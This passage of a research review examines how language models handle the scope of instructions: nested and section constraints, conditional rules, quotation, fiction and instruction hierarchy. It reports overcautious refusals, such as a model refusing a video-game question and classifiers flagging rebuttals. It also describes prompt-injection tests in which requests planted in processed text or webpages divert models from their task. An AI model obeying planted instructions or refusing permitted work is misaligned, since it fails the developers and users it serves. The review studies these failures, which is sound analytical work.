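| Gemini 3 Flash, whole prompts | 74.7 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, individual constraints | 80.4 | 43.9 | 20.5 | 7.9 |

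The scores for whole prompts fall with each level of nesting. On individual constraints, the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, lost more than 30 points between depth 0 and depth 1, but further nesting made little difference. Their whole-prompt scores probably keep falling because deeper prompts have more constraints to get right.

Mao and Chen attribute the sharp drop at depth 1 to training data with few nested constraints, but their other results suggest that missing or unreadable containers account for much of it. Pooled across the seven models, even the hardest type of constraint had a pass rate of 53.5%, yet the models met only about 40% of all constraints on average. Both figures can be correct only if the pass rates by type leave out constraints that the checker never reached, which would have to be at least a quarter of the total.

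The sample checker passes the response directly to a JSON parser. If the full version does the same, it would fail a correct JSON object and everything in it because of just one line of introduction before the object. The user might well be annoyed, especially if another program has to read the output, but the model would not have misread the scope of any constraint inside the object.

The deepest prompts are also rare in practice. Mao and Chen found nested scopes in 411 developer templates, a third of the total. Of these, 255 had one level of nesting, 131 had two, and 25 (2% of all the templates) had three or more. If GPT-5.5's whole-prompt scores are weighted by how common each depth is, with the remaining templates counted as depth 0, its average score is about 73%, compared with 53.7% on the benchmark. This assumes that real templates are as hard as the synthetic prompts at the same depth,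 which nobody has tested.

### LIFT-Bench: constraints on sections

LIFT-Bench has 784 tasks in which a model drafts a document. In most of them, the prompt gives an outline and attaches constraints to particular sections. A document on the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, must have a section in German that traces the event's origins, followed by sections with their own constraints. Each check covers only the relevant section, or one table, list or piece of code within it.

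Its programs count particular words and check constraints such as language and capitalisation. Its judge assesses what a section discusses and whether it has a suitable table, list or piece of code. The final score is a weighted average, with 10% for following the outline and 90% for everything else, so a response earns partial credit for each constraint it meets.

For comparison, Goldstein and colleagues also made flat tasks, with no outline and with constraints that apply to the whole document. Most strong models did much worse on those:

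| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

This looks like the opposite of the results from *ScopeIF* and IFHierBench, where models did best on constraints that cover the whole response. The number of constraints doesn't explain the lower scores on flat tasks. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten or fewer constraints, all but one of the models still did significantly worse on the flat ones. The number of constraints per scope doesn't explain the gap either. GPT-5.5 scored 0.93 on short documents with up to eight constraints per section, and 0.71 on flat tasks with up to six constraints in total. Flat tasks have no outline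 and so earn no credit for following one, but that credit could add at most three points to a score of 0.71.

The two kinds of task differ in more than the scope of their constraints, though. The flat prompts put their constraints in running prose, while the others list them in bullets under each section. The flat checks also cover text that a section check ignores, so an English heading or opening remark could break a rule that the whole document must be in German, but not a rule about one section. GPT-5 nano matched GPT-5.5 on the flat tasks despite being far weaker on the others, which suggests that formatting habits may matter more than general ability on the flat tasks. A fairer test would keep the outline and prompt layout the same and change only the scope of the constraints.

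### How well the LIFT-Bench judge agrees with people

People labelled 305 responses to judged constraints and found 227 valid and 78 invalid. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, had an F1 score of 0.73 when it saw only the relevant text and a short description of the section. When it saw the whole document and the original prompt, its score fell to 0.54 and it accepted 292 of the 305 responses. A judge that accepted everything would score about 0.43, so Gemma barely distinguished valid responses from invalid ones when it had to find the passage itself.

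Goldstein and colleagues saw the same pattern with a second judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, whose score rose from 0.44 to 0.56. Narrowing from the enclosing section to a single table or list made almost no further difference. Most of the benefit therefore comes from removing either the rest of the document or the prompt's other constraints, since the short description omits those constraints too.

Even when shown only the relevant text, the judge accepted 45 of the 78 responses that people had marked invalid. At that error rate, a model that met 80% of its judged constraints would get credit for about 89%. LIFT-Bench therefore probably overstates the performance of middling models somewhat, though the inflation could be larger or smaller than this estimate because the labelled responses were not a random sample.

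### Why the two benchmarks disagree

GPT-5.5 met every constraint on 35% to 49% of IFHierBench's nested prompts, but scored 0.96 on LIFT-Bench's section constraints. Part of the gap comes from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model meets each constraint 96% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all of them on 66% of prompts with ten constraints and 44% of prompts with 20.

However, averaging accounts for only about a third of the gap. GPT-5.5 met roughly 62% of the individual constraints on IFHierBench's nested prompts, still far below 0.96.

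Failures that spread from an outer container probably account for much of the rest. In IFHierBench, if the top-level JSON is unreadable, every constraint below it fails. LIFT-Bench uses Markdown, where headings mark the sections and a stray sentence doesn't make the other sections unreadable. A model that omits a section should lose credit for that section's constraints and a little for structure, but not for the whole document.

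Dividing a document into sections also seems to keep the constraints from interfering with one another. Goldstein and colleagues held the number of constraints on one section constant while adding more to other sections in three steps. With each step, GPT-5.5's score on the section fell by 1.5%, Kimi K3's by 0.4% and GPT-5 nano's by 5.5%. Strong models can evidently follow the constraints on one section without much disruption from those on others. By contrast, the constraints in an IFHierBench tree depend on one another, because a headline can't pass unless the object containing it does. Some types of constraint are also less affected than others by being combined. Vasileva tested prompts with up to 12 constraints and found types that retained more than 80% of their success when a prompt had eight or more.

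The benchmarks also test different kinds of constraint. Much of a LIFT-Bench score comes from requirements about content, such as explaining the history of a championship. Strong models do best on these, and all the leading ones met them almost perfectly. IFHierBench gives no credit for content, such as whether a riddle is good or a news brief is accurate.

These differences make LIFT-Bench the better guide to whether a strong model can track which section a constraint applies to. IFHierBench is more useful to a developer whose software rejects the entire output over one misplaced bracket.

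### Counting errors and misread scope

Four of the five hardest constraint types in IFHierBench involve counting. They concern the number of characters, words or sentences, and the first word of a numbered paragraph. The fifth requires a value from a fixed list. GPT-5.5 met these constraints 82% to 98% of the time when the checker reached them, depending on the type, while the four weakest models met limits on character length 24% to 32% of the time.

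A model that writes a 63-character headline under a limit of 60 probably knew where the limit applied, as with near misses on word counts. Mao and Chen suggest that models have had less practice with character counts, because IFEval has a checker for word counts but none for exact character length. The results from *ScopeIF* support this, since exact values were much harder than prohibitions. A model that reads scope correctly can therefore score low on either benchmark because it counts poorly.

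Mao and Chen also looked for signs of scope in the reasoning that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote before answering. They recorded the order in which the constraints first came up. GPT-5.5 finished one branch of the tree before starting the next on 62% of the depth-3 prompts, and Claude did so on 67%. On the rest, the order was closer to level by level. This is weak evidence that the models plan around the nesting, because the example prompts list constraints branch by branch, and a model that followed the order of the prompt would produce much the same pattern.

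Checks on one part of a response also miss instructions that are applied too widely, as with the report that never names a competitor anywhere. One IFHierBench prompt asks for a rap with a section called "Imagery" entirely in capitals. A rap with every verse in capitals would pass a check of that section, although the user asked for capitals only there.

LIFT-Bench detects some over-application because neighbouring sections can have conflicting constraints. If one section must be in German and the next in Spanish, a model that writes the whole document in German fails the second constraint. Strong models score 0.9 or more on densely constrained documents, which would be unlikely if they often spread constraints in this way. But if the next section has no language constraint, a model could write it in German too without losing a point.

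## Instructions that hold only under a condition

A condition limits an instruction to certain situations, much as "in the summary" limits one to a certain part of the text. For example, "If the customer writes in French, reply in French" applies only to letters written in French. A model has to judge whether the condition holds and apply the instruction only if it does.

### When the condition is false

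Taken literally, "if P, do A" requires nothing when P is false. Given the instruction "If the letter is in French, answer in French", a model that receives a letter in Spanish can answer in any language, including French. But people usually read "if" as "if and only if", which linguists call conditional perfection. Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky pointed out in 1971 that someone who hears "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" will normally assume that they will get nothing if they don't mow it.

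An "otherwise" clause replaces that assumption with a second instruction. If the rule continues "otherwise reply in English", a French reply to a Spanish letter is plainly wrong. Other connecting words divide the cases differently:

| Instruction | Literal demand when P is true | Literal demand when P is false |
|---|---|---|
| If P, do A | Do A | None |
| If P, do A; otherwise do B | Do A | Do B |
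| Do A only if P | None | Do not do A |
| Do A unless P | None | Do A |

"Unless" also tends to suggest more than its literal meaning. "Send a receipt unless the customer opts out" literally allows a receipt for a customer who has opted out, but hardly anyone would want the system to send one.

### Wide and narrow requirements

Suppose a company tells an agent, a language model that can act through software tools, to log every file it opens. For each file, the instruction amounts to "if you open it, log it". Philosophers have two ways of reading such a requirement. With O for "it is required that", they are:

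Narrow: P → O(A)

Wide: O(P → A), which is equivalent to O(not-P or A)

On the narrow reading, opening a file creates a duty to log it. On the wide reading, the agent has a duty from the start not to open a file without logging it. It can meet that duty by logging the file or by never opening it.

Both readings rule out opening a file without logging it, so an agent that logs every file it opens satisfies either. They differ when the agent plans ahead. Suppose it discovers, before opening anything, that the log is read-only. On the wide reading, the agent can comply only by keeping every file closed, so it should stop and report the problem. On the narrow reading, the duty to log begins only once a file is open, so the agent has no reason to hold back. It opens the first file and is then required to log it, but can't. A company that wants an audit trail would almost certainly prefer the wide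 reading.

The wide reading can also encourage bad work. An agent could comply by opening as few files as possible, perhaps guessing what a configuration file contains from its name. This doesn't violate the instruction on the narrow reading either, but on the wide reading it counts as doing what the company asked. Once the agent has opened a file, it has to log it on either reading, because it can't undo having opened it.

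The philosophical debate is mainly about rationality. John Broome defended wide scope in *Normative Requirements* (1999). One attraction of the view is that bad plans don't create duties. If someone intends to rob a bank and needs a getaway car, the narrow reading implies that they ought to get the car. Under the wide reading, they can also comply by giving up the robbery.

Niko Kolodny objected in *Why Be Rational?* (2005) that the two ways of complying are not always equally open. Someone who believes they ought to apologise, but doesn't intend to, can reason from the belief to an intention, but can't sensibly reason from lacking the intention to the conclusion that they needn't apologise. Broome replied in 2007 that requirements of rationality have wide scope in at least one sense of "requirement". Kolodny answered that Broome's account concerned which combinations of attitudes are acceptable,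 whereas his own concerned how a person should get out of an unacceptable one. He thought that, for combinations, the choice of scope comes down to the difference between satisfying a requirement and merely not violating it.

That difference has a large effect on benchmark scores. The *ScopeIF* formula counts a conditional rule as satisfied if its condition never arises, which fits the wide reading. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) leaves such rules out of the score, which fits the narrow reading. If a condition holds in one response out of ten, and a model always breaks the rule when the condition holds, the model scores 90% under the first method and zero under the second. Neither method penalizes a model for doing A when P is false.

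### How small models carry out an if-otherwise rule

A model may judge a condition and then choose a response, or do both in one step, and a correct answer doesn't show which. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) looked for the two steps inside three open models with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters. Each prompt contained the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", eight worked examples and a new number. The model had to supply the next word.

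Their method, activation patching, uses the layered structure of a language model. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every position in the text, and later layers build on those numbers. The researchers run the model on a base prompt and on a second prompt, called a donor. They copy the numbers from one layer of the donor run into the same layer of the base run, then let the base run finish. If its answer changes, the copied numbers carried something the answer depends on. Thavarasa and Sukumar copied only the numbers at the last position of the prompt, so later layers could still draw on the base prompt's own rule.

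They call this a four-donor design, although one of the four prompts is the base. The last two columns show the expected output of the base run after the copy, depending on what the copied layer carries.

| Prompt | Rule | Is the number over 5? | Prompt's own answer | Base run's answer if the layer carries the condition | Base run's answer if the layer carries the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
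| Base | Dog if over 5, otherwise cat | Yes | Dog | Dog | Dog |
| Outcome donor | Dog if over 5, otherwise cat | No | Cat | Cat | Cat |
| Mapping donor | Cat if over 5, otherwise dog | Yes | Cat | Dog | Cat |
| Mapping-null donor | Cat if over 5, otherwise dog | No | Dog | Cat | Dog |

The two donors with the swapped rule can separate the two possibilities, while the outcome donor can't because it changes the answer to "cat" either way. The mapping donor has a true condition but the answer "cat". If the copied layer carries "the condition is true", the base run applies its own rule and still answers "dog". If the layer carries the word "cat", the base run answers "cat". The mapping-null donor gives the opposite pattern, which also rules out the possibility that any large change to the prompt would alter the answer.

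In the smallest model, working in English, the number's own position mattered most at layers 14 and 15 of 34. At layers 20 to 22, copies at the last position followed the condition. The mapping-null donor changed the answer at least 97% of the time, and the mapping donor never did. At layer 23 this reversed, and the mapping donor changed 99% of answers while the mapping-null donor changed none. The model apparently evaluated the condition before selecting the word.

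Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the test in English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala, which gave 18 combinations of model and language. They decided in advance that a combination would pass if, at the layer where the outcome donor changed the most answers, the mapping-null donor changed at least 60% and the mapping donor no more than 20%. Seventeen passed, and Qwen3-8B in Tamil failed because the mapping-null donor changed only 57%. This looks like a flaw in how the criterion picks a layer, since the outcome donor works equally well on layers that carry the condition and layers that carry the answer. Qwen3-8B in Tamil also passed when tested at the layer where the condition showed most clearly.

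The second step was harder to isolate. The researchers trained a small adjustment to the model's internal numbers that swapped "dog" and "cat", and it worked on every held-out test item. If the adjustment had captured a general step for choosing between two answers, it should also have swapped "fox" and "owl" in a prompt that used those words. It did so at most 1.3% of the time in any of the three models, so it was tied to the words "dog" and "cat". In the smallest model, it was not tied to the language of the rule, since the adjustment learned in English still swapped the two words at least 97% of the time when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese.

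This failure is weaker evidence than the first result. An adjustment trained only on "dog" and "cat" can work for those words without capturing anything more general, even if the model contains it. Thavarasa and Sukumar partly addressed this by training one adjustment on two pairs of words together, and it still failed on "fox" and "owl". But they tried only simple adjustments at a few places in the models, so there could be a general routing step in a form they didn't look for.

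The first result is convincing for rules of this kind. In the smallest model, it also held when the condition was a different number threshold, a list of particular numbers, or whether a letter was a vowel, and when the rule had three possible answers. But every prompt included eight worked examples, so the models may have learned the pattern partly from those rather than from the word "if". The rule also always had an "otherwise" and always required one of a few words. The result is therefore weak evidence about a plain "if P, do A", where a false condition should not change the model's normal behaviour, or about a condition that depends on what the model itself has written. Nobody has shown that much larger models work the same way.

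If they do, the method could help developers tell whether a model misread a condition or understood it but failed to act on it. They could check whether the model had judged the condition correctly before it produced the wrong answer.

### Firing and holding back

Qi and colleagues collected 707 long instructions for 50 real agent applications and compared how often models met plain and conditional constraints. GPT-4o met 58.0% of the plain constraints and 35.1% of the conditional ones. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the 15 models on conditional constraints, met 41.5% of them. All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the gap between plain and conditional constraints matters more than the absolute scores.

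To find the cause, Qi and colleagues took the conditional constraints that four of the models had failed, deleted the condition and asked for the same thing outright. If a model then succeeded, they attributed its earlier failure to misjudging the condition. More than 30% of the failures were of this kind. The rest persisted without the condition, so they were mostly failures to carry out an instruction. But deleting a condition also makes an instruction shorter and more direct, which may itself have helped the models.

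That benchmark doesn't count untriggered conditions, so it can't show whether models apply an instruction when its condition isn't met. An earlier study, *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Abilities of Language Models Using Knowledge Tasks* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), did test this. It used quiz questions with rules such as adding one to the correct answer if it is a number and otherwise printing it unchanged. On questions where the "otherwise" applied, models from 1 billion parameters up to GPT-4o were 5% to 20% less accurate than when asked simply to print the answer. Some of that drop may come from general distraction rather than from applying the rule by mistake.

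Newer models also over-apply unwritten conditions. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a question that had spread online, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but if the person only wants to buy a gift card, the answer is to walk. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which a small edit like this removes a practical constraint, then measured how often each model picked the option that the constraint would require.

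| Model | Constraint present | Constraint removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

A perfect model would score 100% in the first column and zero in the second. All ten models in the study followed a constraint that did not apply more often than they missed one that did. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the first column alone and fourth on both columns together.

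A companion test on seven open models varied the distance to the car wash. In every model, the preference for driving rose with distance, and needing the car there raised it by roughly the same amount at every distance. The unstated condition thus acted as one consideration among several, whereas Thavarasa and Sukumar found that a stated rule acted as a switch. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that stating the condition caused the difference in results.

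The most recent figures on written conditions come from *Learning When Skills Work* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines a skill as a reusable set of written instructions for an agent. Its method takes useful behaviours from several versions of a skill, works out when each one helps, and adds each behaviour and its condition to a main skill. In a simulated plant-breeding task, for example, one rule says that if the agent sees pots of unknown seeds and the sink is off, it should turn on the sink and put the pots in it instead of carrying water in a jug.

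Zhang and colleagues then checked whether agents used each behaviour when, and only when, its condition held. Across five benchmarks and four models, including GPT-6-Luna and Qwen3.8-Max, the agents were right in 91.47% of cases on average. The lowest result for any model on any benchmark was 83.93%.

This figure counts both firing and withholding correctly, so a model that rarely fires could still score well. If a condition holds in a tenth of cases, an agent that ignores the rule scores 90%. In another experiment in the same study, the conditions held in 24%, 43% and 35% of the situations examined on three of the benchmarks. If the accuracy test had a similar mix, an agent that never fired would have scored between 57% and 76%, while GLM-5.3-Flash scored between 87% and 94%. Even if all of its errors were failures to fire, it would still have fired in about 70% to 80% of the cases where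 it should have. However, the models may have had an advantage because each one followed conditions that it had helped to write.

The same experiment shows how much over-application hurts performance. The researchers returned the agent to the moment before a decision and compared the main skill with a version that applied the added behaviours whether or not their conditions were met. The table gives the change in the share of tasks the agent completed.

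| Benchmark | Condition true | Condition false |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet editing | +6.6 points | −6.3 points |
| Shopping plans | +2.9 points | −13.0 points |
| Tasks across several apps | +7.0 points | −20.0 points |

In the last two rows, applying a behaviour in the wrong situation hurt far more than applying it in the right one helped. With GLM-5.3-Flash, removing the conditions cut average success across the five benchmarks from 68.25% to 55.27%.

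How well a model appears to follow a condition also depends on its habits. If an agent always runs the tests after editing code, its behaviour under "if you change the parser, run the tests" doesn't show how it read the condition. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test for coding agents, therefore labels each of its 642 rules by whether the model would tend to behave that way without being told. It also treats conditional requirements as a separate kind of rule.

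### Exceptions and stacked conditions

Real rules often combine several conditions. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested whether small decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, follow such rules. Each of 300 cases had a routine medical note with code words planted in it, and a rule to classify the note as an emergency if it contained them. The two smallest models, with under a billion parameters, mostly failed. Models with 3 billion or more followed 85% to 96% of the rules.

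The models did almost perfectly when either of two words was enough. When the rule required both, the result depended on the form of the question. One 4-billion-parameter model complied 48% of the time when it had to choose among several levels of urgency and 100% when it answered a yes-or-no question. The model can evidently interpret the double condition, so its failures when choosing among levels are probably failures of execution.

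The models handled decoy words well, but got only 28% to 31% of cases right when the note had a longer word such as "velvetwood", which contains the code word "velvet". They probably matched the code word inside the longer word and so applied the rule too widely.

Exceptions to exceptions are even harder to interpret. For example, "attach the contract unless the customer has a copy, unless that copy is out of date" requires the attachment if the customer has no copy or an outdated one. A system that ignores the second "unless" handles customers with no copy or a current copy correctly, but it fails to attach the contract for customers with an outdated copy.

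Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested rules with this structure, including an invented law on certifying spacecraft. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 spacecraft cases correctly. The researchers ran the seven failed cases ten more times each, and the model got all 70 wrong. In every failure, it turned down someone who qualified. On simpler rules, with several routes to eligibility but no deep nesting, leading models answered all 43 cases correctly.

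The researchers then tried a prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now wrongly approved 20 cases, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. It was now applying the exemptions too often instead of too rarely. Li and colleagues found a similar result. A prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on questions where a hidden constraint applied, but on their paired scenarios it made the model no better at telling when the constraint was present.

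By April, Opus got only 1.5% of the spacecraft cases wrong, although the model's name hadn't changed. The March failures are poor evidence about current models, but the change shows that a developer can't rely on an old test result. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells a rule engine as an alternative to language models. The engine's perfect score on these cases means little, because it runs the same formal rules that define the correct answers.

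A good test of an exception has to make the exception affect the correct verdict. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for models that enforce content policies, accepts an exception only if it overrides a rule that the conversation breaks. Without this requirement, a model could ignore the exception and still reach the right verdict. The benchmark also requires a replacement standard, which serves as an "otherwise" clause.

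Models seem to do better with exceptions that are familiar from professional life. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested 12 models on honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. One exception allows a doctor to withhold information that would itself seriously harm the patient. The test included cases that met an exception's conditions, cases that didn't and borderline cases. Across all 107 scenarios, the models' recommendations earned 95.9% of the available credit. Only 24 scenarios tested exceptions, but even if every lost point came from those, the models would still have earned roughly 80% of the credit on them. The prompts didn't state the professional rules, so the result reflects what the models had already learned about these professions more than their ability to follow a new exception.

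## Quoted, reported and fictional text

In quotations, reports and stories, it can be unclear whose words an instruction covers. If a user asks a model to be polite and then to translate a rude letter, the translation should be rude, because the request for politeness covers the model's own words to the user, not the letter writer's words to someone else.

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to talk about the word itself. Quoting or reporting what someone said is also a kind of mention. The sentence "Dan said that bananas are poisonous" makes a claim about Dan, so it can be true even though bananas are harmless.

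A system that does not distinguish quoted text from its own words or the user's can apply a preference about its own output to words it is only quoting. It can also follow an instruction in a text that the user only wanted it to process.

### Which preferences reach inside a quotation

A preference for honesty covers what the system itself asserts, not false statements that it translates, attributes to a source or gives to a character in a story. The system still asserts the words around a quotation, including who said it, so making up a quotation is dishonest even if the quoted sentence is true.

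Other preferences concern the effect of words on a reader, which quotation marks may not change. A rule against revealing someone's home address also covers an address in a quoted letter. Whether the rule against naming competitors covers quotations depends on its purpose. If the company wants to avoid giving its rivals publicity, a customer's quotation that names one breaks the rule. If it only wants to avoid criticising rivals in its own voice, the quotation may be fine. The system has to work out that purpose, much as it does with "do not use jargon because it sounds clever".

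### Rebuttals that systems class as harmful

People who argue against a hateful or false claim often repeat it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether moderation systems can handle this. They used 1,826 pairs of texts, in which the first makes a hateful or false claim and the second rebuts it. One rebuttal, for example, says it is inaccurate to call a Covid vaccine an experimental gene therapy. The longest run of words shared by a pair averaged 3.4 words.

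The models had to decide whether each text used the objectionable language or mentioned it. In a separate task, they had to decide whether the text was hate speech or misinformation. GPT-4 had the lowest average error rate on both tasks:

| GPT-4's error | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Took a rebuttal to be using the language | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Classed a rebuttal as harmful | 8.9% | 10.2% |
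| Missed a harmful text | 20.0% | 8.0% |

GPT-4 mistook mention for use about twice as often as it classed a rebuttal as harmful, so it often correctly classed a rebuttal as harmless despite mistaking it for use. But the two errors tended to occur together. GPT-4 classed 15.8% of the rebuttals it had mistaken for use as harmful, compared with 4.5% of the others.

Individual words seem to cause much of the problem. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of rebuttals about Jewish people but only 1.2% of those about women. Rebuttals with words like "fake" or "lies" were more likely to pass, while "mRNA" and "please" were more common in the ones it flagged. GPT-4 also flagged 25% of misinformation rebuttals that contained quotation marks and 9.8% of those that didn't, though the percentages imply that only about 20 rebuttals contained them.

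Gligorić and colleagues then wrote a prompt that defined use and mention, explained that mentioning harmful language does not make a text harmful, gave examples, and told the model to reason step by step. GPT-4's false alarm rate fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate speech and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation. It still caught 77.6% of real hate speech, down from 80.0%, and 89.6% of real misinformation, down from 92.0%. If the prompt had only made GPT-4 more lenient, it would probably have missed much more harmful text, so the model seems to have become better at telling use from mention.

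That result may not apply to refusals. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested safety prompts, including some that tell a model to treat quoted text as content to process. It found that these prompts changed a model's general readiness to refuse more than they improved its judgement of which requests are harmful.

Commercial moderation services have the same weakness. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five of them more than five million queries. The services flagged too many rebuttals and reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group have adopted for themselves, and missed hate speech that used coded language. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), which included GPT-5.1 in its tests, found that fully automated moderation would either remove a lot of harmless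 content or miss a lot of hate speech. Most false alarms came from profane or aggressive posts that did not target a protected group. The study didn't examine rebuttals separately, so it is unclear how often the newest models still misclassify them.

### Fiction and role-play

In a story, a preference for honesty shouldn't prevent a character from lying. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked leading models of 2025 to play 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. In the prompt, they told the model that it was an expert actor and gave it a character profile and a scene. A language model then scored the performance, starting at 5 and deducting points for anything out of character.

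Average scores were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The drop from paragons to villains equals roughly one extra minor inconsistency per character. Models lost the most points on traits such as "deceitful" and "manipulative", and often replaced scheming with open aggression.

Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training. That is plausible, but a general reluctance to write anything unpleasant should have suppressed the aggression too. Either a specific preference for honesty is affecting the fiction, or scheming is harder to write than aggression, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

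A model can play a villain more convincingly without producing more dangerous text. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) used a word-selection method that kept characters closer to their profiles. The safety classifier Llama Guard 4 flagged less than 0.7% of the resulting lines, even for immoral characters.

Some refusals ignore an obviously fictional setting. In an example from *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), the model Qwen3 refused to answer "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?" because killing is illegal, then offered tips on aiming and tactics. With a different prompt, it explained that killing in the game is an action in a fictional setting, but still refused. The second reply looks like a failure of execution, since the model stated the correct interpretation but didn't act on it.

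Reward models may learn such habits from people's choices. *SAFER* (2025) gives two example training pairs. In one, the preferred response explains how to stab an enemy in the back in the game *Dark Souls*, and the rejected response refuses. In the other, the preferred response refuses to write a story that links offensive traits to a French accent. These choices are consistent if the concern is harm to real people, because a stereotype can affect readers' views of actual French speakers. But the reward model is trained only on the choices, so it could learn to favor refusals when a prompt contains the word "offensive", especially if it gives little weight to the rest of the prompt.

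*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a character. This definition is useful for testing whether a detector can find what the model knows while it plays a role. But using it as a standard of honesty would be over-application, because an actor playing someone who believes the earth is flat isn't lying to the audience.

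Models may represent a character's beliefs separately from the facts. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that detect signals in a model's internal activations. The signal for whether people in a character's era believed a statement was almost unrelated to the signal for whether it was true. But the truth signal might partly reflect how plausible a statement sounds, so this isn't firm evidence about belief.

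### Harm that survives translation

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) make the opposite complaint, that models are too willing to process harmful text. They combined 1,357 harmful passages with nine ordinary tasks, such as translating or summarising, and tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models produced harmful output for 51.2% of the passages they were asked to translate. Chu and colleagues argue that a model should stop when it meets harmful text, and cite a code of ethics that requires professional translators to refuse texts that could harm the public.

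Their argument is strong for instructions on making weapons, because a translation makes the information available to new readers. It is weaker for hateful text, which a moderator, a historian or a court may need to understand. Chu and colleagues scored the output with a moderation classifier, which will naturally rate an accurate translation of a hateful text as hateful. A rebuttal at least contains words that reject the claim, whereas any legitimate purpose for a translation appears only in the user's request, if it is stated at all.

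### Instructions inside the material

A text that a user wants translated may itself contain a request. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle this, using a ranking of sources. The system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, ranks first, followed by the user's message, the earlier conversation and then the text that tools return.

In three of the benchmark's harmless tasks, the system message sets a job and the user's message contains the text to process. The user's message also contains a competing request in the conflicting version of each task, but not in the aligned version. In a fourth task, the text is on a webpage, so the main job comes from the user and the competing request from the page. The table shows how well four models from 2024 did the main job, first in the aligned version and then in the conflicting one. The scales differ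 by task, but the maximum is always 100.

| Main job | Competing request | GPT-4o | Qwen2 72B | Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the verbs | Translate into Spanish | 87.3 → 77.2 | 73.4 → 53.7 | 77.4 → 2.3 | 84.3 → 0 |
| Translate a maths problem into Spanish | Solve it | 73.9 → 38.3 | 75.3 → 58.4 | 79.8 → 29.7 | 59.5 → 15.2 |
| Identify the language | Summarise the text | 100 → 99.7 | 100 → 99.5 | 100 → 9.8 | 100 → 6.2 |
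| One of these jobs, on a webpage | The matching request, on the page | 88.6 → 63.8 | 77.6 → 26.2 | 85.3 → 56.9 | 20.3 → 2.2 |

In 61% of the errors on the first three tasks, the model carried out only the competing request. In another 10%, it combined that request with the intended task, for example by listing the verbs in Spanish. In 18%, it attempted only the intended task, but the competing request interfered. For example, a model might leave "translate" out of its list of the verbs in the user's message.

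The wording of the instructions affected scores more than it should have. The average score for translating maths problems across all models was 28.3 when both instructions were mild. It rose to 50.6 when the system message required the translation and nothing else, and fell to 10.4 when only the competing request was strict.

These results combine two mistakes, treating material as an instruction and putting the user's instructions ahead of the developer's. A user who writes "translate this passage" above a passage may want a translation, and a model that provides one may have understood the message and made only the second mistake. The webpage task is a cleaner test of the first, because the user has said what to do with the page and the page's author isn't part of the conversation.

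### Ranking instructions by source

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested only how models rank two instructions that are both clearly meant for them. For example, the system message might ask for at least ten sentences and the user for fewer than five. Six models from 2024 followed a rule 74.8% to 90.8% of the time when it was the only one given. When two rules conflicted, they followed the system message in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases on average. The models' default tendencies often affected the result more than which message a rule came from. All six, for instance, favoured lower case over capitals when nothing in the prompt ranked the two rules.

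Newer models do much better. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) trained models with reinforcement learning on 7,192 examples, half of which had conflicting instructions, and used programs to check the responses. The table gives scores on all of IHEval's tasks with conflicting instructions, including some on security.

| Setting | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-35B |
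|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 25.1% | 42.9% |
| Reasons first | 34.8% | 71.1% |
| Reasons first, with a reminder of the ranking | 46.5% | 91.0% |
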